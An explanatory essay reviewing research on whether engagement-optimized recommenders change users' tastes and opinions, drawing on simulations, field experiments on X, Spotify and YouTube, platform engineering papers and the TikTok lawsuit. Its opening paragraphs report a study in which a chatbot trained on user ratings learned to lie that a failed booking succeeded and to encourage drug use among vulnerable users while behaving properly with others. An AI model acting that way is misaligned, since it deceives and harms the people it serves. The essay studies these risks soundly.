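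The researchers created four situations and about 128,000 opening messages. In one situation, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea. In another, users tell a chatbot therapist that they are tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approve when it encourages them, so it learned to do so. The chatbot's earlier safety training had almost always prevented these behaviours, but they appeared within a few rounds of the new training.

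Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The chatbot still learned to manipulate the vulnerable users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, while treating the others properly. It could tell them apart because the opening messages described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Real users don't come with such descriptions, although a system might infer the same traits from a long history of conversations or viewing.

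These results support the view that optimizers exploit impulses people already have at least as much as the view that optimizers learn to change what people want. In the therapy experiments, each exchange ended after a single reply, so the chatbot could not gain from any later change in the user. It identified users who already rewarded harmful advice and gave them that advice.

In the simulation closest to the argument about changing users, simulated users ask a chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users tried it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. As in the political simulation, the system influenced users first and was rewarded afterwards because the researchers had built that reward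 into the simulation.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the chatbot's training did little to reduce the behaviour but improved its scores on safety tests, which could give its makers false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

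### Simulators built from real data

In each simulation where a learner could earn more reward by changing its users, the researchers had built in a way to change them, and the learner found it. This is good evidence that optimizers can discover such an effect if it exists, even when exploiting it lowers reward at first, but it is no evidence that the effect exists in people or is strong enough to be worth exploiting. Researchers could make simulations more informative by deriving the simulated users from records of real ones.

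Researchers increasingly train recommenders on simulated users, though usually to build better recommenders and not to look for manipulation. A common tool is KuaiSim, a simulator based on records from the video platform Kuaishou. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses it to train recommenders over sessions of up to 20 interactions. The simulated users' responses to videos are learned from data, but their boredom with repetitive content comes from a penalty that the researchers added. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) reports that clicks in KuaiSim varied little between simulated users. If so, a recommender in KuaiSim has little to gain by turning one kind of user into another, and we could infer little about real platforms from its failure to do so.

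*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests whether a simulated user's reactions depend on its history. The researchers chose users who strongly liked a category and changed their past ratings in it from five stars to one. The model then predicted different reactions to the same item. This shows that the model can infer tastes from a history, which a good recommender must do anyway, but not that seeing more of a category would change those tastes.

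*Stay or Stray* (2026) models a recommender and its audience changing together. Mainstream and niche users become more or less likely to visit depending on how well the system serves them, and tests on real-world data showed the same trends that the theory predicts. This is evidence about who stays on a platform, one of the two kinds of shift on the simulated news site, but not about whether those who stay come to want different things.

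*SimUSER* (2025) examines changes in taste using 50 users simulated by a language model. After scrolling through pages that contained only action and horror films, the simulated users gave higher ratings to films in the categories they had seen most, especially after more than 20 pages. This resembles the mere-exposure effect. But a language model is trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, and may also continue patterns in its recent history, so it could produce the effect whether or not real viewers would. The paper calls for further validation.

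Larger logs alone won't solve the problem, because a simulator fitted to them can still misclassify a taste the user already had as one the recommender created.

Simulations can still indicate how large an effect an experiment should look for. With 30 posts, polarising the strongly left-wing user increases total clicks only if each opposing post raises the user's chance of clicking a post from their own side by more than about 2.6%. With 300 posts, an increase of about 0.25% per opposing post is enough, provided it lasts. At that rate, 50 opposing posts would raise the chance of a click from 40% to about 45%. A short experiment with a few hundred people could easily miss a change of that size, but a recommender trained on millions of users might detect it.

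## Do recommenders change tastes and opinions in field experiments?

The simulated users changed because researchers programmed them to. Researchers have tested whether real people change by randomly varying the ratings a recommender displays, the items it suggests, or whether it ranks a feed. Most of these experiments measure political opinions, which are easier to ask about in a survey, and only a few measure tastes.

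A taste is what someone wants to watch, read or hear, and an opinion is a view about how things are or ought to be. Either can change without the other. For example, someone may turn against a politician and still want the same cooking videos, or start watching hours of politics without changing their opinions.

### Ratings that pull other ratings

In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) showed 206 people an episode of a little-known sitcom and asked them to rate it from one to five stars. Most participants also saw a made-up rating, which the researchers presented as a recommender's prediction for them. People who saw a prediction of 4.5 before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw 1.5 and 3.22 for those who saw no prediction.

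The prediction had about the same effect when it appeared after the episode, too late to change how people experienced the programme. The researchers conclude that it probably influenced people as they decided what to answer. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, so people weren't just copying any number they saw.

In another experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues had 61 people rate jokes while seeing a recommender system's predicted ratings. The researchers had raised or lowered many of these predictions by up to 1.5 stars. Each star of distortion moved people's own ratings by an average of 0.35 stars.

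Software that learns from ratings will treat the distorted ratings as evidence of taste. Suppose it overestimates a woman's liking for baking shows by 1.5 stars, shows her that estimate, and then replaces it with her next rating. If each rating she gives is too high by 35% of the error in the estimate she just saw, the error falls to about 0.5 stars after one rating, 0.2 after two, and less than 0.1 after three. The distortion lasts only if something keeps renewing it, such as a shop that inflates the ratings of whatever it wants to sell.

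The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), treats a viewer's preference as "constructed", with the displayed rating as an anchor. But the researchers recorded ratings immediately after people watched or read something. They did not test whether people shown a high predicted rating later chose more items of the same kind, which would be better evidence that the prediction had changed their preferences.

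### Two weeks of podcasts

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment on choices, run in April and May 2019 with 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. A neural network chose the podcasts for one group using each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country.

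Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 29%. To see whether it also narrowed what people listened to, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ s ln(s)

Entropy here measures how evenly a person's streams are spread across 13 podcast categories, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens to a single category scores 0, a nine-to-one split between two categories scores 0.33, and an even split between two scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Personalisation also led more people to try podcasts, so the two sets of listeners weren't strictly comparable, but the estimated effect on people who would have listened either way was almost the same.

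Each person's listening narrowed, while different listeners' choices became less alike. This is compatible with the Netflix experiment, in which better recommendations shifted viewing away from the biggest hits, because a recommender can spread an audience over more titles while giving each person less variety.

The effect reached slightly beyond the recommended row. Streams started elsewhere in the app, such as from the search page or the library, rose by 10%, and the entropy of these streams was about 3% lower. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect what people seek out for themselves. But the library includes podcasts a person already follows, so someone who discovered a comedy show in the recommended row and opened the next episode from the library would add to this effect without having developed a wider taste for comedy.

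Once the experiment ended, the differences shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, both on the home page and elsewhere. If two weeks of personalised suggestions had given people lasting new tastes, some difference should have remained. But the exposure was slight, because the ten suggestions never changed during the experiment and the row vanished as soon as a person played or followed any podcast. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of a feed that someone scrolls through every night for a year.

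Other field experiments have had mixed results on whether recommenders narrow what people consume. Holtz and colleagues cite one in which personalisation reduced variety even in parts of a website that weren't personalised, and another in which a recommender increased the variety of what each person consumed or left it unchanged.

### Does a feed make people less patient?

Economists also count patience, the willingness to give up something now to have more later, as a preference. Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, registered a set of experiments in China that tested whether personalised short videos reduce patience.

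In *The impact of algorithmic recommendation on patience*, Li reasons that a feed that supplies good videos instantly may make people less patient because they no longer have to search, but may also improve their mood, which tends to make people more patient.

Gong and colleagues ran two experiments on whether personalised recommendations affect students' patience, which they measured with questions about trade-offs between the present and the future. In the laboratory, about 300 students browsed short-video apps for a fixed time, and half of them first switched off personalised recommendations. A four-week field experiment with about 200 students assigned a third of them to do the same. The researchers report that switching off personalisation made men more patient but had no effect on women. They attribute the difference to men's preference for more stimulating videos.

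If the result is right, it could link two of the four views. In Becker and Murphy's model of addiction, people who care less about the future form harmful habits more easily, so a feed that made its users less patient would also make them more likely to form a habit of using it.

However, the public summaries don't give the size of the effect. The team registered the study in May 2025, two years after collecting the last data, so readers can't check whether the researchers decided to compare men and women before or after seeing the results. The field experiment would have had only about 67 people without personalisation, perhaps half of them men. As in the Douyin experiment, a result that is significant in only one of two small groups doesn't show that the groups differ.

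### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence on opinions comes from an experiment on X. In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, which showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, asked active American users which feed they used, then paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned one. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment had started on the algorithmic feed, the default.

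Switching people from the chronological feed they had been using to the algorithmic one moved an index of their attitudes to policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching off the algorithm for people who had been using it had no detectable effect, even though this group was three times as large, which made the estimate more precise.

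Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other.

The average answers to individual questions show the same pattern.

| Feed before the experiment | Feed during the experiment | Shares Republican policy priorities | Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | Negative about Zelensky |
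|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The people who were on the chronological feed throughout gave different answers from the other three groups, whose answers were similar to each other. We would expect this if the algorithm changes people's opinions within weeks and the change persists after they stop using it.

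But the researchers assigned people at random only within the first two rows and within the last two. Users had chosen their own feed before the experiment, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and keener on news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. If people who opt out of the algorithm also react to it more strongly, the asymmetry could arise even if the algorithm's effects never last.

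Many of the people on the chronological feed had presumably used the algorithmic one before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016 and it was the default. If its effects were permanent, these people should already have shown them. Either the effects wear off, or the algorithm had changed since these users stopped using it.

The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The feed changed what people thought about current events more than the other feed would have, even if it did so by strengthening leanings they already had, as a defender of the demand view could argue.

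### A changed person or a changed follow list

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed software that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also contained more posts by political activists and less than half as many posts by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but switching away from it had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

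Suppose a man on the chronological feed follows 50 accounts, five of which belong to conservative activists. After a few weeks on the algorithmic feed, he has followed five more activist accounts that it recommended. If he goes back to the chronological feed and all the accounts post equally often, activists now supply 18% of the posts he sees, up from 10%. The algorithm's recommendations still affect his feed after he stops using it.

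Similarly, the researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. This estimate comes from a small part of the sample.

The list of followed accounts works a little like a habit stock, because it lets past use affect present use, but it is stored in the app. Following an activist is a choice and may reveal a new interest, but the man will keep receiving the posts if he loses interest and doesn't unfollow anyone. His opinions might depend on continuing to see these posts, and drift back if someone cleared the list. Or he might have been persuaded for good and keep his new opinions without the posts.

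The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because people were still on their assigned feeds when they answered the final survey, and the researchers didn't alter anyone's follow list. Researchers could test this by moving people back to the chronological feed after seven weeks on the algorithmic feed and restoring the original follow lists of a random half. If opinions returned to their earlier level only in that half, the follow lists were maintaining the change. If opinions didn't return in either half, the people themselves had changed.

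### What switching off can't reveal

Before this experiment, the best-known evidence came from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

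The participants had already been using algorithmic feeds, so the experiment tested what happens when people stop using one, not what happens when they start. If the feeds had already changed their political views, those changes could have persisted after they stopped, and the experiment would have missed them. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of feed algorithms on politics, although many readers took it as evidence against one.

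The result therefore has at least three possible explanations. The algorithm may never have influenced people's opinions, it may have influenced their opinions in a way that lasts without further exposure, or it may have led people to follow accounts that kept influencing them after the ranking changed. The result still suggests that requiring existing users to switch to a chronological feed would do little to change their opinions in the short run.

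Experiments that pay people to leave a platform also cut them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In a similar experiment in 2020, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the effect missed the preset significance threshold. We would expect these results if followed accounts influence political opinions, but leaving Facebook also removes everything else people do there.

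By contrast, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports that opinion polarisation did not change in the four-week experiment on Douyin, either among people who gave up personalisation or among those who stopped using the app. Both groups were probably small. All the participants already used Douyin, so this experiment too tested the effect of switching off personalisation or the app.

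### A session of slanted recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people more one-sided recommendations than usual. They built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. The videos were about gun control in one experiment and the minimum wage in the other three.

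In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four suggestions. The slanted recommender suggested three videos that took the same side as the previous one, and the balanced recommender suggested two. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site.

The slanted recommender changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their opinions. The share of chosen videos that were liberal rose by 6 percentage points for liberals and fell by 12 points for conservatives. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the researchers could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two significant shifts, both in one experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives moved by 0.03, and moderates who had begun with a conservative video moved by 0.05.

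These small effects are less surprising given how little viewing differed. Each person made four choices, so 12 percentage points is about half a video. The finding is good evidence that a somewhat more slanted recommender doesn't transform people's opinions in one sitting, because people choose for themselves from what it offers. Watching one-sided videos may still have an effect. Among moderates who received slanted recommendations, those whose first video was conservative ended up slightly more conservative than those whose first video was liberal, and the difference in later viewing between these two groups was also much larger.

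The fourth experiment showed people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage to test the effect of recommendations that become steadily more extreme, which writers such as Tufekci have warned about. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed at the same level. The researchers also found that extreme videos on YouTube tended to lead to slightly more moderate recommendations, which fits the results from bots that copied real viewers.

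Liu and colleagues stress that they did not test months of exposure or recommendations based on a person's own history. They also couldn't rule out effects on a small number of especially susceptible people. They already had difficulty recruiting enough participants, and they doubt that a controlled experiment of this kind could ever detect much smaller effects. We can't tell from a single session whether an effect too small to measure would add up if repeated every evening for a year or fade by the next morning.

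### Moving hostile posts on X

Researchers changed how warmly X users felt towards the other party by reranking posts in their feeds, although X's own algorithm didn't have this effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) report a ten-day experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed before it appeared. A language model then identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence.

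After three days without any changes, the extension moved such posts far down the feed for one treated group, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. For another, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which increased exposure by 23%. Each treated group had its own control group.

Piccardi and colleagues asked people to rate their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by a similar amount. Both effects are uncertain because their confidence intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the effects were in opposite directions. About three quarters of participants noticed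 no effect on their experience of X, so probably few guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a change in ranking alone can change people's attitudes, and it counts against the view that realistic changes to a feed do little. But the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, and more while scrolling through the hostile one, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

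The results are compatible with those of Gauthier and colleagues, because switching on X's algorithm changes the whole mix of posts, including entertainment and news, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility. A recommender can therefore affect how people feel about their opponents, depending on what it promotes.

The argument that an optimizer will learn to change its users depends on the changed users engaging more, and the experiment also measured engagement. Participants who saw extra hostile posts liked 5.5% of posts, compared with 4.5% in their control group, and those who saw fewer liked 4.2%, compared with 5.0% in theirs. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences in reposts or time spent. So there is no firm evidence that making people more hostile increases engagement, at least within a week and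 in a sample of this size.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training a recommender on engagement. X's algorithmic feed differs from its chronological one in several ways. It favours popular posts, and the posts it showed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. It also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and reflects whatever other choices the company has made. Its conservative tilt could come from any of these. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

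In the Spotify experiment, both sets of recommendations were meant to increase listening, so comparing them shows the effect of personalisation but not of pursuing that goal. Liu and colleagues chose the slant of their recommendations by hand, and Piccardi and colleagues reranked posts by hostility.

The missing experiment would give new users one of two personalised feeds, one trained on engagement and the other on what users say they want to see. Both feeds would draw on the same pool of posts, and everyone would start with an empty follow list. After several months, researchers would move both groups to the same feed, clear their follow lists, and keep measuring their opinions and what they choose to watch or read outside the app.

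Existing plans come closer to this for opinions than for tastes. The registered plan for *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* includes measures of both opinion polarisation and preferences for video topics. However, the researchers randomly assign information about the benefits of switching off personalisation, not the feed itself, and they ask about topics on Douyin, where preferences may reflect what the app has offered.

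A third group in the missing experiment could use a feed trained on engagement over several months instead of on the next few clicks. Comparing this group with the first would show whether training for longer-term engagement makes a recommender change people more, as it did in most of the simulations.

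## Are deployed recommenders trained to change their users?

In the simulations, algorithms that could get more reward by changing their users often learned to do so. A real platform's recommender could learn this only if its training objective counted future engagement and the training could find recommendations that raise it by changing people. Engineers at several platforms have published papers with a fair amount of detail about how far ahead their systems optimize, but very little about what happens to users.

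### YouTube's two attempts to look ahead

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes a recommendation more likely if high rewards tend to follow it. The training counted only rewards from the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation. A video that got someone interested in a topic at 7 p.m. could be credited for what they watched at 9 p.m., but not for anything they watched the following week.

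This software was also only one of many programs that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations. Each update credited a video with what had followed it under earlier versions of the system. That makes it hard for the software to discover a plan that needs several new steps at once, although repeated retraining could build one gradually. In a live test, one improvement to the learning method raised watch time by 0.85%. Both groups had the same reward and horizon, so the result doesn't show the effect of looking further ahead.

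Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, did test the horizon. YouTube's ranking model was myopic at the time. For three weeks, the team gave a small share of users a version that replaced each video's immediate expected engagement with an estimate of its long-term value. The model learned this value from

target = engagement now + γ^(gap/c) × expected value of the next visit

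Here the gap is the time until the user next opens the home page, and c sets how quickly the weight given to a visit falls as the gap grows. If γ were 0.9 and c were one day, a visit a week later would count about 48% as much as an immediate one. The engineers also capped the period at a fixed number of days.

The two versions used the same network design and inputs, and people who received the far-sighted one had sessions with more engagement time. Looking ahead therefore increased engagement time, but it could have done so without changing anyone's tastes. For instance, the software could have recommended the first episode of a series, which is also credited for the episodes that follow.

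The team had first tried the method on simulated users whose interests were designed to change. Watching a video on a topic tended to strengthen a user's interest in it, and good videos kept users in the session longer. A far-sighted recommender could therefore increase engagement by steering users towards the 6 of 20 topics with better videos. Ie and colleagues write that they wanted to see how their methods "learn to influence user interests". The best far-sighted version got about 5% more engagement per session than the myopic one and led users to better videos. The researchers don't report how much of this came from changed interests. In the live test, they measured engagement but not interests.

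### Kuaishou's reward for coming back sooner

Kuaishou went further and made the user's return the thing to optimise. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained software to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where each T is the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. With γ at 0.95, a gap counts for half as much after about 14 sessions. Someone who opens the app five times a day gets through 14 sessions in about three days.

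Whenever a user's app requests more videos, the software sets eight weights, like those in X's formula, for predictions such as watch time, likes and follows, rather than choosing the videos itself. For example, it might learn to give follows a higher weight for people who rarely open the app, if following someone tends to bring them back. The engineers trained separate versions for very active and less active users. They also rewarded the software directly for watch time and interactions, because users' returns to the app are a slow and noisy signal.

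Kuaishou launched the system fully. In a live comparison with an automated search for good weights, people with the new system opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The advantage took about 100 days to reach that size, and much of the growth came in the last 20 days.

This objective satisfies the premise about future engagement more clearly than YouTube's did. A habit of opening the app shortens the gaps between sessions, so a recommender that builds one scores better on this objective, whether or not the person welcomes the habit. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of satisfaction and don't consider habit as an explanation. They attribute the slow growth of the new ranking's advantage to the recommender's training. People who had spent 100 days with the new ranking might also have changed, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

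Recommenders that use reinforcement learning aren't always trained to increase long-term reward. OneRec, a newer Kuaishou system that generates recommendations with a single large model, also uses reinforcement learning. But *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) says that systems like OneRec learn to match the scores of an existing ranking model instead. The researchers, most of whom work for the Russian company VK, trained their own music recommender to maximise likes and listening over a whole session, but have tested it only on recorded data. They also report that the industry still typically optimises for immediate responses such as clicks.

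### Pinterest's search for signs of a lasting return

Pinterest pursued retention without reinforcement learning. Its engineers looked for actions during a visit that tend to precede a lasting rise in activity, and trained their ranking models to encourage those actions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, published in July 2026, describes the method.

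The researchers started with people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers used a statistical model to predict who these people would be from what they did on the day between the two periods. Given one person who became active and one who didn't, the model correctly identified which was which about 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

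Raw counts were misleading, because someone who sees more images also clicks on more of them. Pinterest's engineers therefore divided each person's actions by the number of images they saw and compared the result with that person's own recent average. After this correction, clicks and light browsing across many subjects predicted less future activity. Saving images still predicted more, as did moving from one image to related ones, which the engineers call a "rabbit hole".

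The team then looked at whole sessions. After someone enlarged and saved an image from the home feed, the session continued for 7.8 more feed views on average, compared with 4.5 from the home feed alone. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about two hours sooner than people with shorter sessions.

All of this is correlation, as the engineers acknowledge. Someone who has just decided to redo her kitchen will save pictures of worktops, stay for half an hour and come back the next day, all because of the renovation. If the software persuaded another user to save more pictures, that person might not come back any sooner.

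Pinterest turned the findings into three kinds of reward:

- An image earns credit if saves, downloads or screenshots follow it later in the session.
- It loses credit if people enlarge it and leave almost at once without doing anything further.
- It earns extra credit if someone engages with it although it is unlike anything in their established interests.

The software learns these rewards from what each person did during the rest of the same day. It therefore directly optimizes over a period about as short as YouTube's first system did, and its link to retention weeks later depends on the correlations.

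The engineers then ran randomised tests on the home feed for three to four weeks, which showed that the rewards caused small increases in use. The reward for deeper sessions increased the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%, total time by 0.10% and weekly users by about 0.1%. Penalising images that people quickly abandoned raised time spent by 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer images. The published results don't include whether more than 4% of inactive people became regular users, which was the outcome the search began with.

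The third reward comes closest to training a recommender to change its users. Its stated purpose is to help people use Pinterest for more than their existing interests, because the company thinks this keeps them coming back. In the test, the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of use rose by 0.18%. Some may have developed a new interest, while others may have always liked garden design but never seen any on Pinterest, and many people would welcome either.

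### Product teams as a slow optimizer

Companies train recommenders on a reward, but they also choose between versions of the software using A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to two randomly chosen groups of users, compares the results and usually keeps the version that does better. If it judges by retention, the company as a whole optimises over a longer horizon than any model it trains.

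In the earlier example, one video is worth 60 seconds of viewing every night, while another, which awakens a new interest, is worth 50 on the first night and 65 on each later one. Suppose two myopic rankers differ by accident, and one favours the second kind of video. That ranker loses a two-day test by 115 seconds to 120 but wins a seven-day test by 440 to 420, and the company adopts it. Neither ranker's training rewarded changing the user, and the team can choose the winner without knowing why it won. Krueger and colleagues' simulated learners showed the same pattern when selection among copies revealed an incentive that each copy's own training had hidden.

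Kuaishou's recent papers show how routine such selection is. *PIT* (2026), which reports a 24-day test, uses time spent and LT7, a measure of seven-day retention, as its primary indicators. *FlashEvaluator* (2026), *ConAlign* (2026) and *SWIM* (2026) report increases in LT7 of 0.029% to 0.048%. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that a seven-day test on Kwai, the company's app in Brazil, raised the number of users still active on the seventh day by 0.19%.

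Each gain is tiny, but teams test changes all year. If fifty changes each raised retention by 0.04% and the gains added up, retention would be about 2% higher. Retention could rise this way without the users changing. *FlashEvaluator*, for example, describes a faster way to compare possible lists of videos, and a system that can compare more lists may find better ones.

*ConAlign* is unusual in reporting a measure of users' interests, the number of categories in which each person gave enough positive feedback over seven days. It reports that its engineers' change improved both the feed and retention. But this measure, like the TikTok viewing histories, depends on what the feed offers.

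Selection by product teams is much cruder than training. Training adjusts a model after every recorded response and can learn a different rule for each kind of user. A test yields a few averages for each version, and people have to come up with the versions first. Teams would be unlikely to discover a three-phase plan like the one in the political simulation this way. But they can test anything in the product, including features such as autoplay that are not part of the ranking.

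A longer test can also protect users by revealing harm that the first average doesn't show. When Pinterest first penalised images that people abandoned within a second, overall results for the home feed improved, but further measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and coming back less often. The team found that a half-second cut-off worked better for this group, and in the next test retention rose among both less and more active users.

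Platforms can also measure, to some extent, the combined effect of their changes. According to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Facebook runs thousands of tests a day and keeps a holdout group that receives none of the new features. Comparing this group with everyone else shows how the new features together affect use, but not how much of that effect comes from the product being different and how much from users having changed.

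### How Google measured what its ads taught people

Google's search-advertising team found a way to separate the two. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines whether the ads people saw changed their willingness to click on later ones. The team calls learning to ignore ads "ads blindness" and the opposite "ads sightedness".

An ordinary A/B test mixes the immediate effect of a change with the effect of users changing their behavior over time. Suppose a page with more ads gets 10% more clicks on the first day, but after three months people have become 12% less likely to click on any given ad. Clicks are then 1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97 times their old level. A short test would show a gain, while a long one would show a small loss without separating the two effects.

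The team first solved this by ending the test with a period in which both groups saw the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. This worked well, but the team had to wait until the end of the test for an answer, often about three months.

The second solution gave results while the experiment was still running. The team showed the new version to one group every day, and to a second group drawn anew each day from people who otherwise saw the old version. Both groups saw the same ads on any given day, but only the first had months of experience with them, so comparing the groups showed what people had learned.

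The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each time, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, at about the same rate for all ten. A habit stock that fades by a fixed share each day would produce a curve of the same shape. The accompanying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that whether people became more or less willing to click depended on how relevant the earlier ads had been and how good the pages they linked to were.

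Google then changed its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to include the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

This is the clearest published case of a company measuring how its own system changes people and acting on the result. It supports the premise that what a system shows people affects how they later respond, at least for ads. The measurements are averages over browser cookies, not individuals, and learning to skip an ad is a much smaller change than acquiring a taste or an opinion.

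The same methods could work on feeds, and the team suggests uses beyond advertising. After its 100-day test, Kuaishou could have given both groups the same ranking system and watched whether one group still opened the app more often. It would also have had to account for what the software had learned about each person by then, which was the difficulty with the sleep-reminder experiment. If a test group is redrawn every day, a ranker never keeps the same users for more than a day, so its results can't benefit from changes it makes in them. A team that judged new rankers by such a group's viewing that day would remove most of the incentive to change people, but it would also miss any harm that takes longer to appear.

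None of the papers from YouTube, Kuaishou or Pinterest reports such a measurement. Google had a commercial reason to make one, because people who ignore ads cost it money, and showing fewer, better ads benefited both Google and its users. A feed company that found a new ranking had strengthened people's habit of opening the app would count that as a success, because it would raise retention.

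## What company documents, courts and regulators say about habit-forming design

Companies publish little about how their products change users. Lawsuits can force them to hand over internal documents, so some of the most direct evidence about their aims comes from court cases. But the public often sees only excerpts chosen by one side's lawyers to support their case.

### TikTok's "habit moment"

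Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, using internal documents that the company had given the state in confidence. The state blacked out the confidential passages in the public complaint, but journalists found a way to read them (Texas Public Radio, 2024).

TikTok's documents use the term "habit moment" for the point at which a new user has watched 260 videos within the first week. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the figure appeared in presentations about increasing user retention. Kentucky calculated that, because some videos last only 8 seconds, a user could watch 260 in just under 35 minutes. MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction* quotes the state's allegation that an average user "is likely to become addicted" after that, which is Kentucky's wording rather than TikTok's. The calculation assumes that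 a new user watches only very short videos. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos take more than two hours.

TikTok's 260-video threshold may not show that early viewing forms a habit. If TikTok set it by comparing newcomers who stayed with newcomers who left, the threshold reflects a correlation. The TikTok users whose histories Masood and colleagues collected saw about 330 videos a day, so the threshold may mainly separate people who liked the app from people who barely tried it. Pinterest's engineers faced the same problem when they looked for actions that precede a lasting return. To show that early viewing builds a habit, TikTok would have had to encourage randomly chosen newcomers to watch more in their first week, then check whether they kept coming back more than the others.

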